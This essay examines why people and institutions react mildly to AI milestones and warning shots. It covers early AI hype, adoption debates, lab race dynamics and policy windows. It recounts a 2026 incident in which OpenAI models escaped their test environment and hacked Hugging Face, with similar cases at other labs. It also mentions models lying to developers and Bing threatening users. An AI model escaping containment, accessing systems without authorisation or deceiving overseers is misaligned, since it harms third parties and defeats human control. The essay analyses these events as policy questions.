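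IBM's Watson is a more recent case of a demonstration that raised expectations too high. In February 2011 it beat two champions of the television quiz *Jeopardy!*, and IBM was soon promoting it as an adviser to doctors. The MD Anderson Cancer Center in Texas spent about $62 million on a Watson system for recommending cancer treatments, then shelved it without putting it into clinical use. IBM sold much of its Watson health business in 2022. Winning the quiz showed that Watson could find short factual answers in a large collection of text, which was weak evidence that it could read a patient's untidy records and choose a treatment.

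### How common the optimism was

A few embarrassing cases can't show that people in general expected too much. Muehlhauser (2016) looked into this for the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy by reading histories of AI and tracking down the original forecasts. He concluded that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but later writers often exaggerate how much there was.

One of the most quoted predictions is Simon's claim in 1960 that machines would be able to do any human work within twenty years. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep an advantage in some manual jobs, some kinds of problem solving and face-to-face work with others. A 1970 article in *Life*, also often quoted, reported that Minsky expected a machine with average human intelligence in three to eight years. Minsky denied saying it, and his denial is easy to believe because the reporter also gave Alan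 Turing's first name as Ronald.

Some of the optimism was real, though. The mathematician I. J. Good guessed in 1962 that machines that design better machines would drive an "explosive development in science" in 1978. By 1970 he had moved his estimate for an ultraintelligent machine to 1994, give or take ten years.

The best evidence about the wider field is a 1972 poll of 67 British and American computer scientists who worked on machine intelligence or close to it. Muehlhauser reports that 27% expected computers with adult human-level intelligence within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years, and 42% in more than 50. Nearly six in ten were therefore too optimistic, unless ChatGPT, released in November 2022, counts as adult human-level intelligence. Still, "more than 50 years" was the most common answer, even though the poll was taken near the end of the period of greatest hype.

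Sceptics also defended their views in person. At a panel discussion in 1961, McCarthy told John Pierce, a research director at Bell Labs, that his general picture of computing was "almost completely false". Pierce, who had opened his lecture by admitting he was no expert on computers, replied that he was "not at all converted". When Minsky offered to bet on what computers would eventually be able to read, Pierce asked how long he would have to wait. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory and helped organise the Dartmouth workshop, thought Pierce's position was sound. In 1963 he wrote that machines smarter than people were a long way off, if they ever came.

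Muehlhauser thinks that with less than 15 hours of study at the time, mostly spent talking to optimists, he might well have believed Simon and Minsky, but that with more than 40 hours he would probably have agreed with Shannon and Pierce. This is good support for the view that calm was reasonable, because it suggests that careful research at the time would have led to the correct answer. However, Muehlhauser acknowledges that he is guessing, and that he already knows how things turned out.

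After decades of failed forecasts, the field may have become too pessimistic. In 2006 the organisers of a conference for Dartmouth's fiftieth anniversary asked when machines would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. Of the 123 people who answered, 50 chose "more than 50 years" and another 50 chose "never", according to Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*. The first answer can't be confirmed before 2056. But the failed forecasts are a poor reason to answer "never", because a problem can be harder than people thought and still have a solution.

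### The first-step fallacy

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus thought AI optimists kept going wrong because they read too much into early successes. In a 1965 report for the RAND Corporation, *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, he compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose success in extracting mercury from ore encouraged them to keep trying to make gold. He later called this mistake the first-step fallacy, an idea he credited to the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to believe that if a simple program works, researchers must be on the way to a practical, intelligent machine.

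Early AI programs usually failed on larger problems because of what researchers call the combinatorial explosion. If a program has ten possible moves at each step of a proof, a three-step proof means searching up to 1,000 sequences, which is easy, but a ten-step proof means searching up to 10 billion. A computer a thousand times faster would extend the search by only three steps. Success on a small problem was therefore little evidence that a program could solve larger ones. The computer designer Danny Hillis first visited MIT's AI laboratory in 1974, when it was growing rapidly. He recalled that "the simple demonstrations turned out to be just that" by the time he joined as a graduate student a few years later.

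Muehlhauser expected to side with the researchers who dismissed Dreyfus, but changed his mind after reading Dreyfus's 1965 report. He thinks Dreyfus's criticisms of 1960s AI methods were largely correct, and for roughly the right reasons. He also found that AI researchers hardly responded to the criticisms, and often misrepresented them when they did.

Dreyfus often wrote, carelessly, that a digital computer could not do something when he meant that it could not do it with the methods of the time. The claim about those methods has held up well, but the claim about digital computers has not, since today's language models run on them. His argument was also a poor guide to which individual tasks computers could do. He had mocked the chess programs of the day in his report, and in 1967 he lost a game to a new one, Richard Greenblatt's Mac Hack.

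The computer scientist Julian Togelius made a similar point as a joke two months after the GPT-3 paper. His *A very short history of some times we solved AI* (2020) describes six breakthroughs as an excited observer might have at the time: the Logic Theorist, Karl Sims's simulated creatures (which evolved their own ways of moving), Deep Blue, AlphaGo, GPT-2 and GPT-3. The entries for GPT-2 and GPT-3 are identical.

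Togelius writes that all these breakthroughs deserved the attention they got and did change things, but he objects to the conclusion that human-level AI must be next. He warns that people will stop taking researchers seriously if they announce this after every success. He also sees nothing wrong with moving the goalposts, because people learn something about the task from each success.

This argument is strong for the first four entries. None of those systems led to a machine with broad abilities for many years, so an observer who expected one soon would have been wrong each time. The last two entries look worse in hindsight. GPT-3 could do many tasks that GPT-2 could not, and developers built the much more capable models of 2026 by extending the same approach. Togelius described GPT-3 as offering "surface-level coherent text on tap", which was fair for much of its output but gave little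 indication of what its successors would be able to do.

Calling an inference a fallacy doesn't show that its conclusion is false. A successful first step is weak evidence that the final goal can be reached, and Dreyfus was right to object when researchers treated it as proof. But some first steps do lead to the goal, and his argument offers no way to tell which ones will.

### The demonstrations nobody remembers

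People who compile lists of underrated milestones already know which demonstrations mattered. They list the Logic Theorist and GPT-3 but leave out the hundreds of programs that drew similarly muted reactions and deserved them. Such a list would look the same whether observers were bad at judging AI or very good at it.

A fair sample needs a selection rule that doesn't depend on what happened later. One such rule would be to take every program in *Computers and Thought*, the anthology that Feigenbaum and Feldman published in 1963. It includes the Logic Theorist, Samuel's checkers program, Fred Tonge's program for arranging work on an assembly line, Geoffrey Clarkson's simulation of a bank officer choosing investments, and BASEBALL, which answered questions about one season's games. The editors thought all of these were worth reading about, but few people outside the history of computing have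 heard of the last three.

The number of forgotten demonstrations in a fair sample depends on how often a demonstration turns out to be important. If the share is p, then

*forgotten demonstrations = important ones × (1 − p) ÷ p*

A list of five celebrated milestones leaves out the demonstrations that turned out not to be important. It omits 15 of them if one demonstration in four is important, 45 if one in ten is, and 95 if one in twenty is. In the one-in-ten case, an observer who gave each of the 50 demonstrations a 10% chance of being important would have been well calibrated, because five of them were. But someone who looked only at those five would conclude that the observer had badly underrated every one.

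Detecting a real bias would take a larger sample. Suppose observers give demonstrations, on average, a 10% chance of becoming important, but 20% do. By the usual statistical standards, a researcher would need about 85 demonstrations to have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference. About 17 of those would be important and 68 forgotten. The researcher would also need to know what people thought of each one when it was new, and hardly anyone records their opinion of a program they expect to forget.

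Lists of failed predictions have the same fault, because their compilers know which predictions failed. Muehlhauser examined a well-known collection of 65 forecasts of human-level AI and found that about 70% came from three groups: the earliest AI scientists, a circle of futurists from the 1990s, and people questioned by one interviewer in 2011 and 2012. He also suspects that early researchers who doubted rapid progress had less reason to write about it. Most early papers in the field made no forecast. The notorious predictions may therefore exaggerate how excited people were about AI, just as the lists of ignored milestones exaggerate how complacent they were.

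### Slow adoption

A person can also accept that a demonstration is important and still see no reason to hurry. The steam engine is the usual example. Roots of Progress' *Big tech transitions are slow* (2024) describes an imaginary observer in 1712 who saw Thomas Newcomen's first practical engine, used to pump water out of mines, and realised that engines would one day power factories, ships and carriages. The observer would have been right, but the change took about two centuries. The economic historian Nicholas Crafts, whose work the IMF (2025) describes, found that steam brought its gains to the economy only after 1830.

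The Princeton computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan applied this idea to AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, published in April 2025. They compare AI to electricity and the internet, and expect it to transform the economy over decades. They divide the process into four stages. Invention produces new methods, such as language models, and innovation turns those methods into products. Individuals and firms then adopt the products. In the last stage, diffusion, adoption spreads through society, often with changes to organisations and laws. A laboratory demonstration belongs to the first stage, and each later stage has its own obstacles.

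Electricity had little visible effect on productivity for nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. Factory owners gained little by replacing a steam engine with an electric motor. The gains came once they redesigned their buildings around production lines and changed how they hired, trained and organised workers.

Safety slows development too. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, played chess against itself and within hours was better than any person. Self-driving cars also improve with experience, but they took more than two decades to develop because a car can't learn by crashing thousands of times.

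Kapoor and Narayanan add that tests tend to exaggerate how useful a system is. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 scored in the top 10% of candidates on the American bar exam, but they argue that the exam mostly tests legal knowledge, which is what a language model is best at, and tests little of the judgement that lawyers need in practice.

The argument is easiest to assess with numbers. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI will be able to do most office work within ten years, and a 10% chance that, if it can, firms will reorganise quickly enough to let it. The chance that AI transforms office work in that time is

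*0.5 × 0.1 = 5%*

If a spectacular demonstration raises the first probability to 90%, the chance of a transformation rises only to 9%. Someone who completely changed their mind about what AI can do would still have good reason to carry on almost as before.

Kapoor and Narayanan apply the same reasoning to disappointments. In September 2025, they wrote in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, that readers who had moved towards their view after the poor reception of GPT-5 had misunderstood the view, and that a breakthrough the next day should not count against it either. This is consistent, but it means that evidence for the view has to come from how people use AI. They cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. They also note that almost a year after OpenAI added "thinking" models to ChatGPT, fewer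 than 1% of users tried them on a given day.

The best-known reply is *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* by the AI Futures Project, which had published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI overtakes humans within a few years. The group argues that Kapoor and Narayanan studied the most cautious users, such as hospitals buying a tool to predict sepsis, when the boldest users will determine how quickly AI is adopted. Doctors started using ChatGPT while hospitals were still deliberating, and the group cites one study in which 76% of doctors used it for clinical decisions. In another study it cites, adoption among legal professionals rose from 19% to 79% in a year.

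Kapoor and Narayanan answer that most such use is mundane. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% of doctors said they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. The gap between 12% and 76% is so wide that the surveys must have used different questions or sampled very different doctors. Neither figure is enough to establish how deeply medicine has adopted AI.

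The AI Futures Project makes a stronger argument when it challenges the idea that capability and adoption are separate. A sufficiently capable AI system might help a firm work out how to use it, whereas electric motors could not help a factory owner redesign the factory. It can also fit into an existing job much as a new assistant would. In the example above, suppose the demonstration also raises the chance of quick reorganisation from 10% to 40%. The chance of a transformation then becomes 0.9 × 0.4, or 36%, instead of 9%. Much of the dispute is about whether a demonstration of capability should change the estimated chance of quick reorganisation.

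The group also thinks that average adoption is the wrong thing to measure. It cares most about adoption by governments, armed forces and AI laboratories. Laboratories face little regulation and know the technology better than anyone. If they use AI to do AI research, progress could accelerate while most offices are still deciding whether to adopt AI.

The AI Futures Project's final objection is about acting under uncertainty. In March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two camps in the debate over the coronavirus. "Growthers" extended the curve of infections and expected a disaster. "Base-raters" doubted that the worst would happen because the world rarely changes so fast. The growthers were right, and the group thinks people who are calm about AI are making a mistake similar to the base-raters'. But this is one example chosen in hindsight, and the group itself mentions the 1910 scare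 over Halley's Comet as a possible counterexample. It replies that it is only asking people to weigh the risks as well as they can. That is a fair request, but it supports taking precautions against a possible disaster more than expecting one.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan made clear that slow adoption doesn't protect against deliberate harm, because an attacker doesn't have to go through the slow process of changing an organisation. They base their case for calm about misuse on improving defences, such as software security and the screening of synthetic DNA orders, and they complain that governments have done too little of this. So the 40 years electricity took to change factories are not a good reason to relax about a new model that can find security flaws.

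### What the results of 2025 and 2026 change

The argument from narrowness has weakened the most. It relies on the record of chess, checkers and theorem-proving programs, which each succeeded at one thing and then failed to become general. But those programs were narrow because their designers had built each of them for one kind of task, which anyone could check. The models of 2026 write software, answer legal questions and prove theorems, often with no retraining between tasks. An observer who expects them to turn out narrow because earlier programs did is applying the record of one kind of system to another.

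In *AI is not a normal technology*, the blogger theahura (2026) accepts that "AI cannot do X" was once the sensible default, but argues that the burden of proof has now moved to people who still believe it. That seems right for tasks close to those that AI already does well. It is less convincing as a claim about everything people do, because developers have made the fastest progress where a computer can check the answer, as it can with a proof. A system may be general enough to attempt most tasks but still do many of them unreliably.

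The argument about adoption has held up better, since AI's successes in mathematics have little bearing on how fast hospitals or law firms change. The economic evidence still supported it in the spring of 2026. The journalist Derek Thompson, who thinks AI is abnormally dangerous, agreed that average growth and American unemployment below 5% were what one would expect from an ordinary general-purpose technology. In November the historian of technology Lee Vinsel wrote in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (2026) that people were adopting generative AI "in the most normal way imaginable".

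These observations are weaker evidence than they look, because national statistics would probably seem normal in the early years of either a slow or a fast change. Software development is a better test, because AI is unusually good at programming and programmers need little permission to use it. If employers still take decades to reorganise that work, the case for slow adoption will be much stronger. If they do it in a few years, people who expect a long delay elsewhere will have to show that regulation, safety or office habits are slowing adoption in each industry.

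Narayanan told a conference of machine-learning researchers in July 2026 that the framework holds "unless and until" something breaks the pattern, such as AI systems that repeatedly improve themselves. He doubts that any single laboratory result will suddenly put everyone out of work, as he explains in *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026). But he and Kapoor had already conceded that they were more likely to be wrong if self-improvement arrived. A demonstration of an AI system making large, sustained improvements to AI research would therefore give them a reason to change their minds, even if nobody outside the laboratory had used it yet.

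## The view that people notice but institutions do not act

Someone can judge a demonstration correctly and become more worried while their company or government carries on as before. According to the third view, most muted reactions to AI occur because competition, lobbying, unclear responsibility or the lack of a ready plan keeps organisations from behaving differently, even though people's beliefs change roughly as they should.

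Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, published *Policy on the AI Exponential* in June 2026, a month before the Hugging Face breach. The essay compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to greet another tree. Governments are slow, but AI companies can change their plans quickly without asking Congress. If their staff are worried and the companies still don't slow down, there must be a reason other than slow government.

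### Why worried organisations carry on

The usual answer for the companies is competition. Suppose four leading laboratories each choose whether to race or slow down. Whatever the others do, racing leaves a laboratory 5 units better off commercially, because it either gets ahead or avoids falling behind. Each laboratory that races also adds 2 percentage points to the chance of a disaster that would cost every laboratory 100 units. The value of racing, to the laboratory that does it, is

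*5 − 0.02 × 100 = 3 units*

so all four race. None of them gets ahead, because they have all done the same thing, and each faces an 8% risk of disaster, an expected loss of 8 units. If all four had slowed down, none would have lost anything.

Now suppose a frightening incident convinces all four that each racing laboratory adds 4 points to the risk. They have doubled their estimate of the danger, but racing is still worth 1 unit to each, so they keep racing and the expected loss rises to 16. An outsider might conclude that they had ignored the incident. Their behaviour would change only if the estimate rose above 5 points, or if they could agree to slow down together and check that the others had done so.

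Lobbying can weaken a government's response. A safety rule gives each member of the public a small benefit but puts its costs on a few companies, so the companies have far more reason to pay for lobbyists. A legislator who believes that AI is dangerous may therefore still vote for a weak law. Institutions may also fail to act because responsibility is unclear. If an incident could be a matter for the police, the courts, a security agency or the company itself, each may expect one of the others to deal with it.

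### Focusing events

Political scientists have studied what happens when a shock does lead to a new law. For *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon interviewed officials, congressional staff and lobbyists who worked on health and transport in Washington. He found that problems, proposals and political conditions develop more or less separately. A policy window opens when the three come together, and it usually closes soon afterwards.

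People often have a proposal first and wait for a problem to attach it to. Kingdon's example is urban public transport, which its supporters promoted first as a solution to traffic jams, then to pollution and then to the energy crisis. Those who start drafting a proposal after the window opens are usually too late.

Thomas Birkland applied this idea to disasters in *After Disaster* (1997). He defined a focusing event as a sudden, rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at about the same time. This is close to the definition of a warning shot. Birkland compared hurricanes, earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents. A well-organised group of scientists and engineers concerned with earthquakes already knew what they wanted from Congress, and hearings after earthquakes dealt with reducing future damage. There was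 no such group for hurricanes, and the hearings focused more on relief for the victims.

The *Exxon Valdez* oil spill of March 1989 fits the pattern well. Congress had argued for about 14 years over who should pay for spills, so it had several bills to choose from. It passed the Oil Pollution Act in August 1990, 17 months after the accident.

Aviation security shows how several shocks can fail to bring reform before one does. Presidential commissions recommended tighter airport security after a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 in 1988, and again after TWA Flight 800 exploded in 1996 in what many people first took for a bombing. Airlines objected to the cost and delay, and much of what the commissions recommended had still not been done in September 2001. Within ten weeks of the 11 September attacks, Congress passed a law putting federal officers in charge of screening passengers.

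These cases don't show that a prepared proposal is enough. Most proposals fail after years of waiting, and people write fewer books about shocks that changed nothing. Birkland partly avoided this selection bias by studying whole classes of events, including forgettable ones. Still, the research suggests asking what plans already existed when an AI incident happened, as well as how alarming the incident was.

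### Whether warning shots work

Some people who worry about AI expect a visible incident to persuade governments to act where years of argument have not. They reason that governments mostly react to things that have already happened, and that after an incident campaigners can ask legislators to respond to a known failure rather than a forecast. Amodei once wrote that much stronger action would depend on "stronger evidence of imminent, concrete danger than we have today". If people like him mean this, such evidence should change what they do.

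Engineers may also learn from an incident. Plane crash investigators learn things from wreckage that no one could have worked out in an office, and a real AI failure might be just as instructive.

*Will there be warning shots?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the opposing case. It points out that people used to say the world would take notice if an AI system ever lied to its makers or tried to escape. Systems have since done both in laboratory tests, and the supplement describes the response as "a collective shrug". It also rejects the comparison with engineering. After a fire killed the crew of Apollo 1 in 1967, NASA could trace the probable cause to particular wires and pipes, whereas an AI company whose model misbehaves usually retrains it without finding out exactly what went wrong.

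Its most interesting argument is that people may draw the wrong lesson from an incident. A superintelligent system wouldn't make a clumsy attempt that people could stop, so any survivable disaster will come from a much weaker system. If a terrorist used AI to make a biological weapon, for instance, AI companies might say that the world urgently needed better AI to defend against pandemics.

Gwern later made a related point about Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which threatened some users in 2023. In this account, whether an event is a warning shot depends on what people conclude from it. Since nothing terrible happened, anyone who prefers to can call the threats a minor bug. Even people who define a warning shot by the danger it reveals can disagree about what a particular event revealed.

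*If Anyone Builds It* gives two historical examples. After COVID-19, governments could have banned research that makes viruses more dangerous, since a laboratory leak was at least a possible cause, but such research mostly continues. The attacks of 11 September led to a huge response, including the invasion of Iraq, a country largely unconnected with them. Some American officials had already wanted to overthrow its government, and the attacks gave them the opportunity.

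COVID-19 is a less one-sided example than it appears in the supplement. Governments paid for vaccines that reached the public within a year, which was possible because researchers had spent decades on the underlying technology. As Kingdon's account would predict, governments acted quickly where a solution was nearly ready and did much less where specialists disagreed about both the cause and the remedy.

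The two sides therefore disagree less than they seem to. *If Anyone Builds It* allows that a minor disaster could lead to a ban on superintelligence if people in government had prepared for one. They still disagree about how much an unprepared public and government would do, which the summer of 2026 tested.

### The Hugging Face breach

In July 2026, OpenAI models under evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. The harm was limited, and many people immediately called the incident a warning shot.

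Booth (2026), in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, reports that Hugging Face went to the police about an attack before it knew who was responsible, then announced the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI announced that its own models had carried out the attack.

US officials and lawmakers reacted within two days. By 23 July the White House was monitoring the incident, according to Revell (2026) in *White House monitoring after OpenAI models escaped containment*. That day, members of the House of Representatives unveiled the AI Kill Switch Act. According to Stan (2026), in *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models*, the bill would make the top AI companies build a way to shut down their models and let the Department of Homeland Security order them to use it. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a broader bill, the FRONTIER Act, the same day.

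Within days, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three other organisations during testing, and Meta reported a comparable case in early August, according to ABC News' *New warnings about the risks of AI to humanity* (2026). These disclosures made it harder to treat the breach as one company's mistake.

People inside the laboratories reacted too. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally" and that it forced the company to pause training its models. By 30 July more than 1,100 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei, had signed a statement asking the American government to support an international effort to pace AI development. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down*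 (2026) lists the objections, including that the industry was asking Washington to stop work it could stop itself. The four-laboratory example partly answers this objection, because a company can sincerely want everyone to slow down and still lose by doing so alone.

In late August, OpenAI published a technical report on the breach and METR published an independent one. On 3 September, two House members, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, proposed security standards for AI agents. *Lawmakers unveil new bill to secure AI agents* (Sabin, 2026) presents the proposal as a response to the breach.

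The Senate's inquiries began on 10 September, seven weeks after OpenAI's disclosure. Josh Hawley, a Republican who chairs a subcommittee on disaster management, opened an investigation and gave OpenAI until 1 October to answer. *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* (Kapko, 2026) reports that he called the company's conduct "reckless" and accused it of withholding details from the outside investigators. The same day, Democratic senator Chris Van Hollen asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models. OpenAI replied that it had investigated thoroughly, published its findings and was strengthening its security.

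On 29 September, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology sued OpenAI under California's law on unauthorised access to computers. The group asked the court to forbid such access in future but did not seek damages. OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit". The same day, President Trump and the heads of the largest AI companies signed voluntary safety standards (CBS News, *Trump and major AI executives sign "morally binding" voluntary controls*). Everett and Gold (2026) also reported that day, in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, that negotiations over a binding law had stopped.

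Hawley's subcommittee held its hearing on "rogue AI" the next day. Altman had declined to appear, according to *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026). Marius Hobbhahn, whose company Apollo Research tests AI models for deception, told the senators, "These are our warning shots."

The question of who is responsible came up repeatedly at the hearing. Hawley thought a company should pay for whatever its systems break. Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that negligence and product-liability law might already cover such cases, but he expected years of confusing court decisions. Criminal law is harder to apply because it usually depends on a person's intent, and in these cases nobody may have intended the harm. Ohm suggested strict liability, under which a company pays for certain kinds of harm even if it was not careless.

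Joni Ernst, a Republican, also raised competition, saying that China would not pause if the United States did. Gary Peters, a Democrat, shared some of that concern. Ruben Gallego, another Democrat, doubted that a government which restricts the internet so severely would let AI agents run loose. He makes a good point about agents that escape control, which are a problem for any government. But it is less reassuring about a race to build more capable models, because China could keep tight control of its agents and still develop models as fast as it liked.

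By then, a federal law before the November election was very unlikely. The senators negotiating the stalled bill had seen it as the only realistic chance of passing one, but Ted Cruz, the Republican who chairs the relevant committee, told Everett and Gold that the committee could now take the bill up only in the session between the election and the new Congress. Congress has a long record of such inaction. ABC News' *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup* (2026) notes that a bipartisan group of senators recommended in 2024 spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI and safeguards for it, and that little followed.

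### Why the reporting laws did not cover it

OpenAI had no legal duty to tell anyone what its models had done, though two states had recently passed laws on reporting AI incidents. California's SB 53 was in force, but New York's RAISE Act was not due to take effect until January 2027, and Booth reports that it wouldn't have applied anyway. Both laws require large developers to report critical safety incidents, which broadly means those that risk more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

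California's full definition covers theft of a model, or loss of control over one, if someone dies or is injured. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, which is defined using the figures of 50 people and $1 billion. The remaining category requires no actual harm. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around the developer's controls, but only if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, as defined by the same figures. A lawyer could perhaps have argued that the breach belonged in this last category. But nobody was hurt, and a company deciding for itself whether to report could easily have justified not doing so.

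A law focused mainly on mass harm will miss most warning shots, because a warning shot does limited harm by definition. In aviation, by contrast, American pilots and air traffic controllers have since 1976 been able to report near misses confidentially to a programme run by NASA.

Lobbying is part of the explanation. Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, wrote that the version the legislature passed would have required OpenAI to disclose the breach. He attributed the absence of that requirement from the final version to lobbying by OpenAI, the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and others. Bores is not neutral about changes to his own bill, but the two texts did differ and the companies did lobby.

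A reasonable argument for a high reporting threshold is that an agency that receives thousands of trivial reports may overlook the important one. An OpenAI employee told Booth that models had escaped their test environments before and that related incidents had been "happening for a while". A lower threshold would therefore bring in more reports, but repeated incidents of this kind are also what a regulator would most want to know about.

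The gap in the law probably made little difference to what the public learned about this breach, because Hugging Face had already announced the attack and OpenAI came forward five days later. The gap matters more for incidents that have no outside victim to report them. Andy Kim, the senior Democrat on Hawley's subcommittee, worried at the hearing that policymakers had no idea how many such incidents there were.

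Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman, had proposed a remedy before the breach. The House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), dated 23 June, would make the companies that build the most capable models tell the Secretary of Commerce about safety incidents, breaches of security and dangerous abilities. PolicyRisk's *AI Incident Reporting Act* gives the deadline as seven days and the penalty as up to $2 million per violation, with each further day without a report counting as another violation. The government would learn of a breach like OpenAI's, but the public might not, because the reports would be confidential.

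### What the public thought

Polls show Americans were already worried about AI well before July 2026. In Pew Research Center surveys, the share who were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, in the months after ChatGPT appeared. It was still about 50% in 2025. In a 2023 poll for the AI Policy Institute, a campaign group, 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development down and 8% wanted to speed it up.

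In October 2026, after the breach, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC published a poll titled *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*. Polls in 2023 found broadly the same thing. To show that the breach changed anyone's mind, pollsters would have to ask similar people the same question shortly before and shortly after it. These polls asked different questions, and by October people had also heard several other warnings.

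The breach may not have been able to change public opinion much. In a YouGov poll from October 2025, most Americans already thought it likely that AI would escape human control. Like Minsky with the Logic Theorist, they had little reason to revise their views when they read that a model had escaped from a test.

Those who follow AI closely changed their views more, especially after the August reports. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz writes that many people had become far more alarmed, and he thinks they were right to. But his readers and acquaintances are much more interested in AI risk than most people. Lambert had the impression that many others were unsure what to make of the breach. Both accounts are informal, and both may be right.

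### Jacob Coxon's resignation

On 8 September Jacob Coxon, who had been a researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic for three years, announced that he was leaving Anthropic. He wrote that the companies cared more about beating each other than about safety and were "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, broadly agreed in his reply and put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade at more than 10%.

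Coxon's resignation was largely what motivated a Senate safety bill, according to people who knew about the talks, cited by LaCasse in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*. Cruz, the Democrat Amy Klobuchar and the Senate Republican leader, John Thune, were negotiating the bill by 10 September. The draft would have given AI companies a duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but would also have overridden state laws, according to Stan (2026) in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

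A resignation is much weaker evidence of what AI systems can do than a security breach is. It might still be good evidence of what informed insiders believe, which is hard for a senator to find out in other ways. It is also easier to understand, because anyone can see what it means when someone leaves a well-paid job because he thinks his employer might get people killed, while judging a breach takes some technical knowledge.

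Another possibility is that the breach prepared the way for action and the resignation prompted it. Hawley's letter to Altman cited both. A coalition of campaign groups also cited the summer's incidents and the whistleblowers together in a letter to the Senate dated 16 September, published by Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). The letter asked for binding federal standards, compulsory independent audits and freedom for the states to go further. Most of the groups had existed for years and could write such a letter in a few days. Kingdon and Birkland found this kind of preparation to be important.

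OpenAI was by then lobbying for a law as well. On 9 September its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, wrote that the company wanted compulsory national safety requirements, and it urged congressional offices to "act now". This contradicts the simple claim that companies block every rule. A company may well prefer one national law that it helped write over fifty state laws written without its help, and it can support a law while working hard to weaken the details.

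### Anthropic's training delay

Anthropic took the most concrete step of any company after the summer. Amodei had said on 12 September that the industry needed to slow down, and that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months unless companies spent more time on safeguards. On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, he announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run for its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. Smaller-scale research would continue. Anthropic also paused the general release of new frontier models until it had better filters against misuse.

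In *Reacting to Dario's 'We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2'* (December 2026), the AI Futures Project forecasters' median estimate was that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by 2 to 3 days, only about 5% to 7% of the length of the delay.

That ratio is less surprising than it sounds, because other companies do not stop when Anthropic does, and the danger arrives when the first of them builds a dangerous system. Anthropic's researchers can also keep developing better methods during the pause and use them in January. The estimate comes from a model with many uncertain assumptions, but it would have to be off by a factor of ten or more for the pause to postpone the danger by even a month. Anthropic may still benefit in a way the estimate leaves out, because six weeks of security work makes its next model safer.

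If Amodei believes what he said in September, the delay seems far too short. He can reply that a longer one would hand the lead to less careful companies, which is why the situation in the four-laboratory example is so hard to escape. Even before the breach, Anthropic had suggested a coordinated slowdown in which all the leading laboratories would take part and could show that they had slowed. The mathematician Noah Giansiracusa told Scientific American, in *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, that he didn't think the proposal was genuine. The delay is some evidence against him because it set Anthropic back somewhat, although six weeks is also about the longest a company could wait without losing much.

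Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, had made a similar complaint about earlier slowdowns. He told Fortune (2026) in early September that temporary changes of pace were a good first step, but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" that applied to every leading laboratory.

### What the breach changed

Much of what happened after OpenAI disclosed the breach on 21 July would have happened anyway. The White House had issued an executive order on AI security at the beginning of June. Khan (2026) recounts in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* that in the same week OpenAI published a proposal for a federal law, and Obernolte and Trahan released a draft called the Great American AI Act. The FRONTIER Act of 23 July is one part of that draft. Rep. Trahan's office (2026) dated its summary of the bill 21 July, the same day as the disclosure, so the sponsors can't have written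 the bill in response. At most, the breach affected when they introduced it.

| Response | Under way before the breach? | Likely effect of the breach |
|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Reporting Act, June | Yes | None on its origin |
| FRONTIER Act, 23 July | Yes, as a draft in June | Perhaps its timing |
| AI Kill Switch Act, 23 July | Partly; California's governor vetoed a similar requirement in 2024 | Direct cause of the bill |
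| OpenAI's pause in training | No | Direct cause |
| Bill on AI agent security, 3 September | Not clear | Main reason its sponsors gave |
| California's laws on AI audits, signed 9 September | Yes, since 2025 | Small |
| Senate talks on a safety bill | Not clear | Secondary to Coxon's resignation |
| Hawley's investigation, the lawsuit and the hearing | No | Direct cause |
| Voluntary standards, 29 September | Partly, through the June order | Added pressure |
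| Anthropic's delay, 30 November | Partly; it had proposed a joint slowdown | Indirect; Amodei said no incident prompted it |

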